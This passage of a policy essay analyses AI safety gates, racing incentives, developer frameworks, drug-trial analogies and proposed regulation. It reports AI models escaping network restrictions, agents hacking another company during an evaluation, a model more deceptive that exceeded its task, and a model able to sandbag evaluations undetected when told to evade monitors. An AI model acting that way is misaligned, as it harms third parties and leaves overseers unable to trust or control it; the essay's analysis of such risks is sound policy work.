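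A clause like this could make a rival more careful. In the two-team race without gates, where each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, suppose team A announces that it will always stay 0.1 above whatever B chooses. B can no longer gain ground by cutting safety, because A will follow it down. It wins about 60 per cent of the time at any level up to 0.9, so it prefers 0.9, where a win is least likely to end in disaster, and A goes to 1. The chance of disaster falls from 50 to about 6 per cent. (This is a new calculation from the equations of Armstrong and colleagues.)

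OpenAI's clause is a much weaker deterrent than team A's announcement. It allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards in response to a less careful rival but does not require it to, and OpenAI must first investigate, while the rival keeps its advantage. A developer that does not expect OpenAI to react, or does not care, will not change its plans. In that case the clause can only lower safety, and the least careful company sets the level that everyone else has to stay above. Polborn's model, in which the loosest player determines the risk for all, fits this case well.

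Rivals also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models already in use. If dangerous help is available elsewhere, OpenAI's release adds less risk, and the same safeguards may seem sufficient. The duty to acknowledge a change publicly is in the clause on adjusting requirements, so it does not necessarily apply to this routine judgment.

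Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race with public capabilities, the leader chooses a level of safety proportional to its lead even though no policy requires it. A promise to pause only when well ahead therefore requires little more than a self-interested leader would do in that model, and it doesn't apply in a close race, where the model predicts the least safety.

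Google DeepMind similarly warned in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. So all three companies have told their competitors that their standards are conditional. None has said exactly how much a rival would have to do before those standards changed, so the threat is probably too vague to deter anyone.

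### Testing time in April 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers days to evaluate its latest models, when earlier models had received months. The gate was a set of tests for dangerous capabilities before release, and competition and a faster release schedule created pressure to shorten it. In The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's chief of preparedness, argued that automation had allowed the company to strike "a good balance".

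OpenAI's updated framework, published the same month, made automated testing official policy. Advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it wanted tests that could keep up. It kept the expert-led deep dives to check that the automated tests were measuring the right things.

Both accounts can be true. If automation can do in a day what once took testers a month, a shorter test may be just as thorough. But some of the disputed testing depends on people having time to try things. The *Preparedness Framework* treats the result of any single attempt to bring out a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what it can do. Fewer days of skilled attack would lower that bound and make it easier for a model to pass. Whether the shorter testing amounted to a waiver depends on how much it missed, and nobody published a comparison of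 long and short tests on the same model.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

Astra, the first model to reach a Critical threshold, tested the strictest part of OpenAI's framework. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model, which it was preparing for release. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It did so before it was certain, an approach that puts the burden of proof on the developer. It also planned to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

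By then OpenAI had another reason to slow down, because agents in one of its evaluations had broken into another company's systems in July. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models meant for deployment. The largest planned run remained on hold until OpenAI restarted it on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The release began two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

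Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and controls that meet a Critical standard. The pause OpenAI described in August was narrower, since some training and evaluation of Astra continued under the new controls. Another passage of the framework requires only safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, which a partial pause can satisfy. OpenAI also writes the standard for ending a halt, so the framework does not fix how long a halt lasts. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but had not yet done so by mid-August.

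OpenAI then split the last milestone in two. Ordinary customers would get Astra with strong refusals and filters, while its advanced cybersecurity functions went first to a small group of testers and later to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Splitting a release this way means a developer loses much less revenue by keeping a gate. Most customers do not buy a model to find security flaws, so OpenAI could get most of the value of a release while still restricting the capability that had triggered the gate.

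Some results suggest that the safety work was real. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round the models' cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations designed to draw models into attacking the surrounding security systems instead of solving a hard task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI made these measurements itself, and they do not show how much of the improvement came from the delay and how much from training it had already planned.

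Future gates may also be less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI has seen this mainly under such instructions, and overall it found Astra less likely to break safety rules. Still, a developer that relies on reading a model's reasoning may have to spend more on the next gate to keep it as accurate as the last.

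The safeguards also inconvenience legitimate customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it, even in tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI expects to reduce this friction after launch. Customers will complain at once when a false alarm disrupts their work, but a missed attacker may go unnoticed for months, so commercial pressure after a release mostly favours looser safeguards.

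### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and reporting what it had done. It was more deceptive in tests than the previous version and sometimes went beyond its task without asking.

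The timing was awkward for OpenAI because its annual conference for software developers began the next day and, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes, Anthropic launched a new model on the day the news came out. OpenAI still did not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, and on 18 November it named the model as one it was holding back. It intended to keep the underlying model and train it further with reinforcement learning for later versions, so it lost time and a product launch but not the whole investment.

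Two features of the case made this gate easier to keep than most. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so OpenAI gave up only what the new version would have added. The failure would also have bothered paying customers, since a model that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions is a worse product. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the developers had made the model less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Because commercial incentives partly favour a gate that protects customers, this case is weaker evidence of how a developer would treat a model that satisfied its customers but endangered everyone else.

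### Gates on internal use

A gate on internal use delays the company's own research, and few outsiders would notice if managers waived it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months. As a developer hands more of its research to its models, such a gate delays more of its work.

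Until 2026, OpenAI's gates were concentrated at release. That summer it added more at the earlier milestone of internal deployment. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reported that in July OpenAI paused the internal deployment of an experimental model that kept looking for ways around its restrictions. OpenAI resumed limited deployment after fixing the weaknesses the model had used. Before using Astra internally, it required an alignment evaluation that could block the model. It also extended monitoring to models in training and testing. In August it estimated that this monitoring requires about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it covers.

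How a pause ends affects whether it encourages safety work. A fixed two-week pause ends on the same day regardless of how much anyone has improved. But after July, OpenAI also let individual pieces of research resume only once each met the new security requirements, and it moved safety and alignment research to the secure systems first. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president of the company, saying that people could not proceed with their work for "as long as it takes". This condition gives researchers who want to resume their experiments a strong reason to help with security, even if they usually work on making models more capable.

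The new arrangements did not always work quickly. On 20 September, a model in training got round its network restrictions. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI stopped the run only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. Its August rules had asked staff to pause within 30 minutes whenever they could not dismiss an alert of the most serious kind. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the November post. It has since built a control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That removes the technical delay, but someone still has to decide to interrupt expensive research for what may be a false alarm.

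### Separating the gates from the incidents

Nobody can observe how much safety work OpenAI would have done on Astra without its framework. The company gave two reasons for slowing down in August, the July incident and Astra's test results, and the incident alone might have been enough. In the example of the developer as its own gatekeeper, an incident raises the share of future harm that the company expects to bear, so it may repair a model it would otherwise have released. A framework that had no effect could therefore look effective in a year with an incident.

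Comparing models partly addresses this. After July, OpenAI required monitoring for all training and evaluation that used tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When it concluded on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It also reserved its strictest security level for Astra and for cyber-related work. The July incident affected all these models, so the additional measures for Astra were probably due more to the capability finding. But a cautious company might have monitored its most capable model more closely even without a formal threshold.

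The public record also omits some failed gates, because outsiders hear about a delay when a company announces it but may never learn of a shortened test or a private waiver. The announced cases therefore make developers look more careful than they are on average, and nobody outside the companies can estimate by how much.

Anthropic's record has the same difficulty. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's confirmation that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents came to light in late July. The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November is more informative because, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it.

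### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. In Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, Amodei calls the delay proactive and says it let the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

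The announcement includes a figure for how many people changed jobs, which is rare in this record. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese account of Amodei's essay, reports that in recent months Anthropic had moved several dozen technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pre-training and running models, and was moving over a hundred more. They would otherwise have done capability work, so the company was giving up capability staff, as well as time, for safety. Some of them might have moved anyway after the summer's incidents.

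If a rival has a 5 per cent chance of finishing first each week, as in the earlier example, a developer that delays for six weeks has a 26 per cent chance of losing its lead. The risk to Anthropic is probably lower, because smaller research projects continued and finished products kept appearing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, so the delay affected a model that was far from earning money. The same critic quotes Amodei on a more damaging decision. He wrote that Anthropic probably lost much of a lead of several months by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

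Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original November date or can check the new one. There is some independent evidence of a delay in the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, filed on 26 October. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pre-training a new base model by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The shares rose by about 7 to 10 per cent on the day the essay came out, but this is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay, because a major index was adding the stock at that day's close, which forces some funds to buy.

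### The 14-day wait

In the same essay, Amodei announced an experiment with a different kind of gate, a fixed waiting period that luck and test-taking skill cannot shorten. For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. During the wait, the model can work on safety and security if Anthropic has judged it safe for internal use.

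The wait is short enough to slow Anthropic's research only slightly. Reuters reports a finding by METR that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Suppose research goes exactly twice as fast with the new model as with no AI. If the company used no AI during the wait, it would spend 14 days on work that would take 7 with the new model, and the next model would arrive a week late. Anthropic can keep using its previous model in the meantime, so the actual delay is shorter.

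Amodei wants the law to require all frontier developers to wait an initial 60 to 90 days. By the same calculation, that would delay a successor by at most 30 to 45 days. A developer that accepted such a delay alone would risk falling behind, which fits Reuters' interpretation that the shorter period reflects competition and investor pressure.

The rule is also hard to enforce inside a company. Much of the work on making a model follow instructions better, or on finding faults in its training, serves both safety and capability. Anthropic decides whether a project counts as safety or capability research, and a team that wants the new model on its first day has a reason to describe its project as safety research.

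## Evidence from drug approval and scientific races

Only a few safety gates for AI models are on record, so their effect is hard to isolate. Biologists have raced each other many times, and drug companies have put their products through staged tests for decades, so researchers can compare hundreds or thousands of similar projects in those fields.

### A race to publish protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data, so quality can be measured without relying on opinions of the paper. The team that publishes first gets more of the credit. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used 20,434 structures, each the first of its protein, to measure how this competition affects the work.

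Teams keep their projects secret, so competition is hard to observe directly. Hill and Stein instead predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only facts known beforehand, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein. They call this prediction the project's potential, and they expected projects with higher potential to attract more rivals. The table compares proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

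| Effect of high potential | Ordinary laboratories | After subtracting the effect in groups that care less about publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a race with another team | Up 3.8 percentage points, from about 6% | Not given |
| Time from collecting the data to depositing the structure | About 2.5 months shorter | Over 4 months shorter |
| Quality score | 0.7 standard deviations lower | 0.4 standard deviations lower |

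The last column addresses the objection that promising proteins may simply be harder to work on. Publicly funded structural-genomics groups aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, and they published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, against 83 per cent for other laboratories. If difficulty alone explained the lower quality of work on promising proteins, quality should fall equally in both. It fell much less in the genomics groups. They also spent longer on promising proteins, while other laboratories spent less time on them. Hill and Stein consider 0.4 a cautious estimate, because the genomics groups may feel some competition too.

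Speed alone did not make the work worse. The genomics groups deposited their structures over a year sooner on average, partly because they rarely waited to publish a paper first, and the structures were at least as good. OpenAI's shorter tests in 2025 are therefore not by themselves evidence of carelessness.

The main doubt is whether competition lowers quality. Structures that ended up in a race were hardly worse than the rest (0.02 standard deviations, well within the margin of error). Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the fear of a rival, which recorded races measure poorly, so they also compared human proteins with others, because human proteins attract more competition. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and their structures were 0.2 standard deviations worse. If races explained the whole difference, going from no chance of a race to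 certainty would lower quality by about 7 standard deviations, which is hard to believe. Either the recorded races capture only a small part of the competition scientists feel, or human proteins differ in some other way that affects quality.

Hill and Stein provide more direct evidence from a survey experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly told each one that a rival was either unlikely or very likely. Those told that a rival was very likely planned to finish in 11 months instead of 17, and their score for planned checks was 3.4 per cent lower. Answers from 8,237 researchers across several sciences mostly showed the same pattern. However, the projects were imaginary, only a minority of the scientists contacted replied, and they may have been reluctant to admit that they would skip a check.

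Winning these races brings only a modest advantage. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a protein structure were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish, although the winners received more attention. A race can therefore make people hurry even when coming second is still worth a lot, as it usually is for a company selling an AI model.

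The archive accepts protein structures without a minimum quality standard, so it provides evidence about a race without a gate. About 35 per cent of the structures from ordinary laboratories miss a resolution standard that one researcher proposed for designing drugs, and a gate at that level would have stopped them. Without one, other teams solved many of the poor structures again, at about $120,000 each, and eventually recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion in total since 1971. Poor protein structures mostly waste money, but an unsafe AI model can do harm before anyone replaces it.

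### Three trial phases

Drug trials are the best-known sequential gates. Phase 1 mainly tests whether the drug is safe, and at what dose, in a small group of volunteers. Phase 2 tests whether it seems to work, often in a few hundred patients. Phase 3 usually compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of people. The company then asks a regulator for permission to sell the drug.

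Each phase costs more than the last, so a company avoids most of the expense if its drug fails early. The figures below are invented, and costs are in millions of dollars.

| Phase | Cost | Chance of passing | Share of drugs that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 20 | 35% | 60% |
| 3 | 100 | 60% | 21% |

The company spends 38 per drug on average, and about one drug in eight passes all three phases. It would spend 125 on every drug if it ran the phases at the same time, and 113 on average if it ran them in reverse order.

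In the earlier example of two gates with different costs, the developer did better by starting with the expensive one. That developer paid for safety work that raised its chance of passing. A drug company cannot improve a molecule by testing it, only find out whether it is any good, so it should start with cheap tests that catch many failures. An automated test for dangerous capabilities also mostly provides information, so it belongs early too.

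A phase 1 result still applies when phase 3 begins because the drug stays the same. A company may adjust the dose, but changing the molecule would normally mean starting the trials again. AI developers, by contrast, routinely retrain a model between tests, so a pass on an early test may not apply to the later version.

The order of drug trials also protects volunteers, since thousands of people take a drug only after a few dozen have taken it safely. Releasing an AI model to a limited group first could protect later users in the same way, if the developer watches for harm and waits long enough to see it.

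### Slow tests and the choice of project

A slow evaluation stage can affect which projects a company starts, as well as how hard it works on them. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) studied this in cancer research in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research*. A trial that measures survival produces results fairly soon in patients with late-stage cancer. It takes much longer for early-stage cancer, and longer still for a drug meant to prevent the disease.

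The delay matters to a company partly because patents have a fixed term. Suppose a company files for a 20-year patent two years before trials begin. Four years of trials leave 14 years of protected sales, while 12 years of trials leave only six. Companies may also care too little about distant profits. Either factor would discourage them from developing drugs that need long trials, even if those drugs would save more years of life.

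Budish and colleagues collected new data on cancer trials and found less investment in drugs for patients whose treatments take longer to reach the market. They conclude that private research favors shorter projects and that the value of the lost years of life appears large. The main doubt is that early-stage cancers may receive less research for other reasons, such as surgery already working well or the science being harder. Comparing private and public trials helps address this doubt because public funders depend less on income from patents.

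AI developers face a different time limit, because a model loses value as rivals release better ones. If a model would stay competitive for six months, a three-month test uses up half of that time. The developer may then prefer products and safeguards that it can test quickly. Harms that appear only after months of use, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, would get less attention than harmful answers that a tester can find in an afternoon.

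Budish and colleagues consider three remedies. One is to let trials measure an outcome that appears sooner than survival, such as whether a tumour shrinks. This lets long projects finish sooner, but it adds a bias if patients whose tumours shrink do not live longer. A safety benchmark is also a substitute measure and can mislead in the same way. Another remedy is to subsidise projects with long trials, which avoids this problem but requires someone to choose the projects.

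### Vaccine trials that overlapped

In the invented example, running all three phases at the same time costs an extra 87 per drug. Since only one drug in eight succeeds, each success would have to earn about 690 more by arriving sooner to cover this. Few companies could expect that from an ordinary drug, though a country in a pandemic may lose far more in a week.

In 2020, Covid vaccine makers moved partway towards parallel gates by overlapping their trial phases. Moderna gave its first volunteer a dose in March, started phase 3 in July and received emergency authorisation in the United States in December. It did not wait for complete results from one phase before starting the next. But it had early phase 1 results before phase 3 began, so the first gate could still have stopped a vaccine that was clearly dangerous or useless.

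Companies built up production of Covid-19 vaccines before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and governments paid much of the cost. The US government helped fund Moderna's trials and production, and would have lost that money if the vaccine had failed. Its first order from Pfizer was payable only if the vaccine was authorised, so Pfizer carried more of the risk itself. Upfront funding reduces what a company loses if it fails, while a conditional order increases its reward for success. In an AI race, a bigger reward for whoever finishes first would also give developers more reason to hurry.

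In the two-gate example, an AI developer could take both tests at once, with the public refunding its safety work for the second gate whenever the model fails the first. The developer would then face the same costs as with sequential gates, but without the delay. It would choose a 0.69 chance of passing the first gate and 0.89 at the second, compared with 0.80 at both without the refund. The refund would cost the public 0.09 per model on average. It therefore buys speed, but the developer does less work for the first gate because failing there costs it less.

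The vaccines still had to pass large phase 3 trials, but for emergency authorisation the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose, much less than it would normally want for full approval. The trials were also too small to reliably detect very rare side effects, and running the phases one after another would not have changed that. Among 15,000 vaccinated people, a side effect that affects one person in 100,000 has only a 14 per cent chance of appearing at least once.

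Drug regulators can accept some remaining risk because the harm falls mostly on the people who take the drug, and doctors can stop using it when they learn of harm. AI models can also harm people who never chose to use them. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, which had not accepted that risk as a customer. Developers also cannot withdraw a model's weights after publishing them.

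The public also had an unusually good reason to pay for speed in 2020, because every month without a vaccine meant more deaths. An AI developer that finishes a month earlier may mainly take business from a rival. Public money for overlapping safety tests would therefore make the most sense for models whose benefits are large and do not depend on which company releases first.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

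Regulators can also face time pressure. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which in return has aimed to review 90% of new drugs on time. The deadline is six months for drugs that offer a major improvement. For other drugs, it was initially 12 months, then 10 from 1997. If the agency missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff.

In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before these deadlines had more safety problems later. FDA officials challenged the data. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues revisited the question in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), covering a longer period and adding further checks.

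Their evidence on timing covers 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. They estimate that, under the six-month deadline, the approval rate among drugs still under review rose eightfold between the fourth and sixth months and fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. For other drugs, approvals bunched at 12 months while that was the deadline, and at 10 months after Congress shortened it. Approvals did not bunch this way before 1992. The peak moved with the deadline, which is hard to explain unless the deadline caused it.

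The evidence on safety comes from 337 drugs. Carpenter and colleagues compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at other times. They adjusted for the disease, the year, the company's experience, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and whether the review was urgent. The intervals in the table and the figure for alerts are calculated from their coefficients.

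| Later event | Approvals just before a deadline, compared with others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning (the most serious kind on a US drug label) | Odds 3.3 times as high | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | Odds 6.9 times as high | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts (247 drugs) | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Withdrawal of one form of the drug, such as a tablet strength | Odds 1.5 times as high | 0.8 to 2.9 |

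If 2 per cent of other drugs were later withdrawn for safety reasons, odds 6.9 times as high would mean a withdrawal rate of about 12 per cent. The interval is wide because there were few withdrawals, so a few errors in the data could change the result considerably.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli claim to have found such mistakes, and obvious differences between drugs that the 2012 analysis left out. After corrections, they find the link between deadlines and safety problems is neither robust nor statistically significant. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also signed the FDA's 2008 challenge, so both sides had taken positions in this dispute before these analyses.

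Another, simpler explanation for the link is that reviewers can approve an easy drug early, while a worrying one keeps them busy until the deadline. Drugs approved at the last moment could then have more problems even if nobody rushed. Carpenter and colleagues tried to reduce this difference by matching similar drugs, but acknowledge that matching cannot remove it. I would treat the bunching of approvals before deadlines as established and its effect on safety as unproven.

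If deadlines do lower safety, the damage may come from the tasks left until last. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of a rush to finish drug labels, which tell doctors about risks and safe use. Carpenter and colleagues found that outside advisory committees reviewed fewer drugs after the deadlines took effect. At an AI developer, the tasks most exposed to a fixed launch date would be the final safeguards test and the decision about who gets access.

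This evidence leaves out the patients who benefited from earlier approval, and the study includes no rejected drugs, so it cannot show whether deadlines changed the number of false fails. The study concerns a gate that drug companies cannot waive, since a company and its rival both have to wait for the FDA's decision. An AI developer runs its own gates and can move its launch date whenever it likes, but its managers, unlike an FDA reviewer, directly bear the consequences of moving it.

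## Rules that change the reward for skipping safety work

Unlike a drug company waiting for FDA approval, an AI developer that skips or shortens a safety test usually releases its model sooner and keeps whatever it earns by doing so. Several proposed rules would take away part of that reward, and a few weak versions already exist.

### A minimum review time for every rival

Suppose every developer had to submit its finished model to a reviewer and then wait 30 days before release. A developer could run four weeks of its own tests during the wait, so cutting them to one week would not let it release any sooner. It would still gain by skipping safety work that has to happen before submission, because submitting a week earlier would let it release a week earlier.

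Developers could get around the rule by submitting an unfinished model to start the clock, then continuing to change it during the review. Restarting the clock after every substantial change would prevent this, although developers would then try to present one large change as several small ones.

The nearest US measure is voluntary. The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The figure in an earlier draft was 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

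The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 10 November, would make reviews compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the National Security Agency (NSA) would have 30 days to examine a model and could take 30 more. A substantially modified model would need a new review. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

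That last clause puts more pressure on reviewers than the FDA's deadlines do, because a late FDA review does not put the drug on sale. If a completed review stops 80 per cent of unsafe models, but one review in four runs out of time, 40 per cent of unsafe models get through instead of 20. A developer with something to hide would also gain by answering questions slowly, unless the clock stopped while the reviewer waited for an answer.

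Government reviewers could easily fall behind the pace of releases. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases at 49 days in the first part of 2026, down from about 170 days in 2023. If five developers each released a model every 49 days and each review took 30 days, the government would be reviewing about three models at any time. If each review took 60 days, it would be reviewing about six.

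A shared waiting period is fair only to the companies it covers. If a rival not covered by the rule has a 5 per cent chance of finishing first in any week, as in the earlier examples, a company that must wait 30 days has a 20 per cent risk of losing its lead, rising to 48 per cent if it must wait 90 days. The June order applies only to models above a classified threshold for cyber capability, and R&D World notes that cheap open-weight models, many of them Chinese, currently fall below it. For now, these models are more likely to take customers from the leading companies than to overtake them. The AI Futures Project says that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker American models to copy or steal.

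### Retest limits and complete records

Retests let an unsafe model pass by luck, as the earlier example of five free tries showed. A developer with a lot to gain from release does less safety work when it can keep retaking the test.

A limit on attempts reduces both problems, and a complete record of attempts makes the result easier to interpret. Suppose a safe model passes 90 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 10 per cent. A safe model is then nine times as likely as an unsafe one to pass a single attempt. But if the model does not change between attempts, an unsafe one is 729 times as likely to fail four times and then pass. An evaluator who sees only the final pass would take it as evidence that the model is safe, while one who sees all five results would conclude that it is probably unsafe.

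Developers could get around a limit on test attempts by giving a slightly altered model a new name, or by rehearsing in private and submitting only the version that did best. Rehearsals do little damage if the official test uses new questions, because a version that was merely lucky in private has to be lucky again. Deciding when a repaired model should get another attempt is harder. Requiring a documented repair first, and keeping the old failures on record, would let a developer fix real faults without giving it unlimited chances to pass by luck.

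AI law does not seem to limit retests yet. Drug regulation has something close to the rule's reporting requirement. Since 2007, US law has required companies to register most trials beyond phase 1 in a public database, which makes a failed trial harder to hide.

### An evaluator the developer neither chooses nor pays

An evaluator that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to pass doubtful models. Suppose it earns $2 million a year from the developer and thinks that failing a model carries a 30 per cent chance of losing three years of that income. Failing the model would then cost it $1.8 million on average. If wrongly passing the model would cost it only $1 million in expected damage to its reputation, it has a financial incentive to pass. A public body could remove the expected $1.8 million loss by assigning evaluators and paying them from a levy on all developers.

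The developer could still weaken the test by restricting access or withholding internal records. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* therefore proposes giving several outside assessors the same access as employees and averaging their estimates using the same weights for every company.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, commits each company to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. It creates neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A company can therefore choose an auditor it expects to be lenient.

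Government testing comes closer to the rule. Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) access to unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, and that testing can continue after release. But participation is voluntary, and CAISI has no permanent basis in law.

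An evaluator that is independent of developers can still depend on politicians. A CAISI director who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI lost the job after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. A Cato Institute policy analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware warned that the June order could let officials act against companies they were in conflict with. Publishing the standards would make this harder, but the framework for the June reviews was still secret in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* also reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose who took part.

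Compulsory evaluation also tends to protect established companies, because much of its cost does not depend on a company's size. A review costing $10 million would take 1 per cent of a $1 billion research budget but 20 per cent of a $50 million one. Anthropic has proposed federal rules that would cover a developer only if it builds very large models and has either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). This would spare small companies the cost, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

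### Penalties that reach what the gate missed

Liability makes developers expect to pay for more of the harm their models cause, and it can apply to dangers that no one tested for. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while hiding risks to minors. A safety evaluation that tests for help with biological weapons would not detect risks of that kind.

Liability is the weakest deterrent for the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it owes. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $0.5 billion. A precaution that costs $1 billion and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $2.5 billion but the developer's expected payment by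 only $0.25 billion, so the developer skips it.

Compulsory insurance could fix this if the insurer could pay the full loss. A fair premium would be $5 billion without the precaution and $2.5 billion with it, so taking the precaution would save the developer more than it costs. This works only if the insurer can check that the developer took the precaution. Otherwise the premium is the same with or without it, and the insured developer has even less reason to be careful.

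Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance could reduce harm in frontier AI, but that the market is unlikely to bring this about on its own. Trout, who works at an AI underwriting company, recommends a narrow insurance mandate for catastrophic risks and a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its members. Each developer would then have a financial interest in its rivals' safety. The mandate would bar pure captives, which are insurers that a company owns to insure itself, because they leave the risk with that company.

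If liability depends on what a developer knew, the developer may avoid tests that would produce evidence against it. Trout favours liability without proof of fault, which would remove that reason to avoid testing. But no liability rule can be enforced after a catastrophe that leaves no working courts, and even an ordinary lawsuit may end years after the race that caused the harm.

Two bills before Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Either bill could cover an incident like the one in July, when the agents did damage during an evaluation, before any release gate applied.

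### Gates before internal use

A safety review that applies only at release leaves a developer free to use a dangerous model for its own research. It may even encourage this, since the model can help build its successor while the developer waits for permission to release it. The June order has this gap because its review takes place before trusted partners get access, and the developer's own staff may have used the model for months by then.

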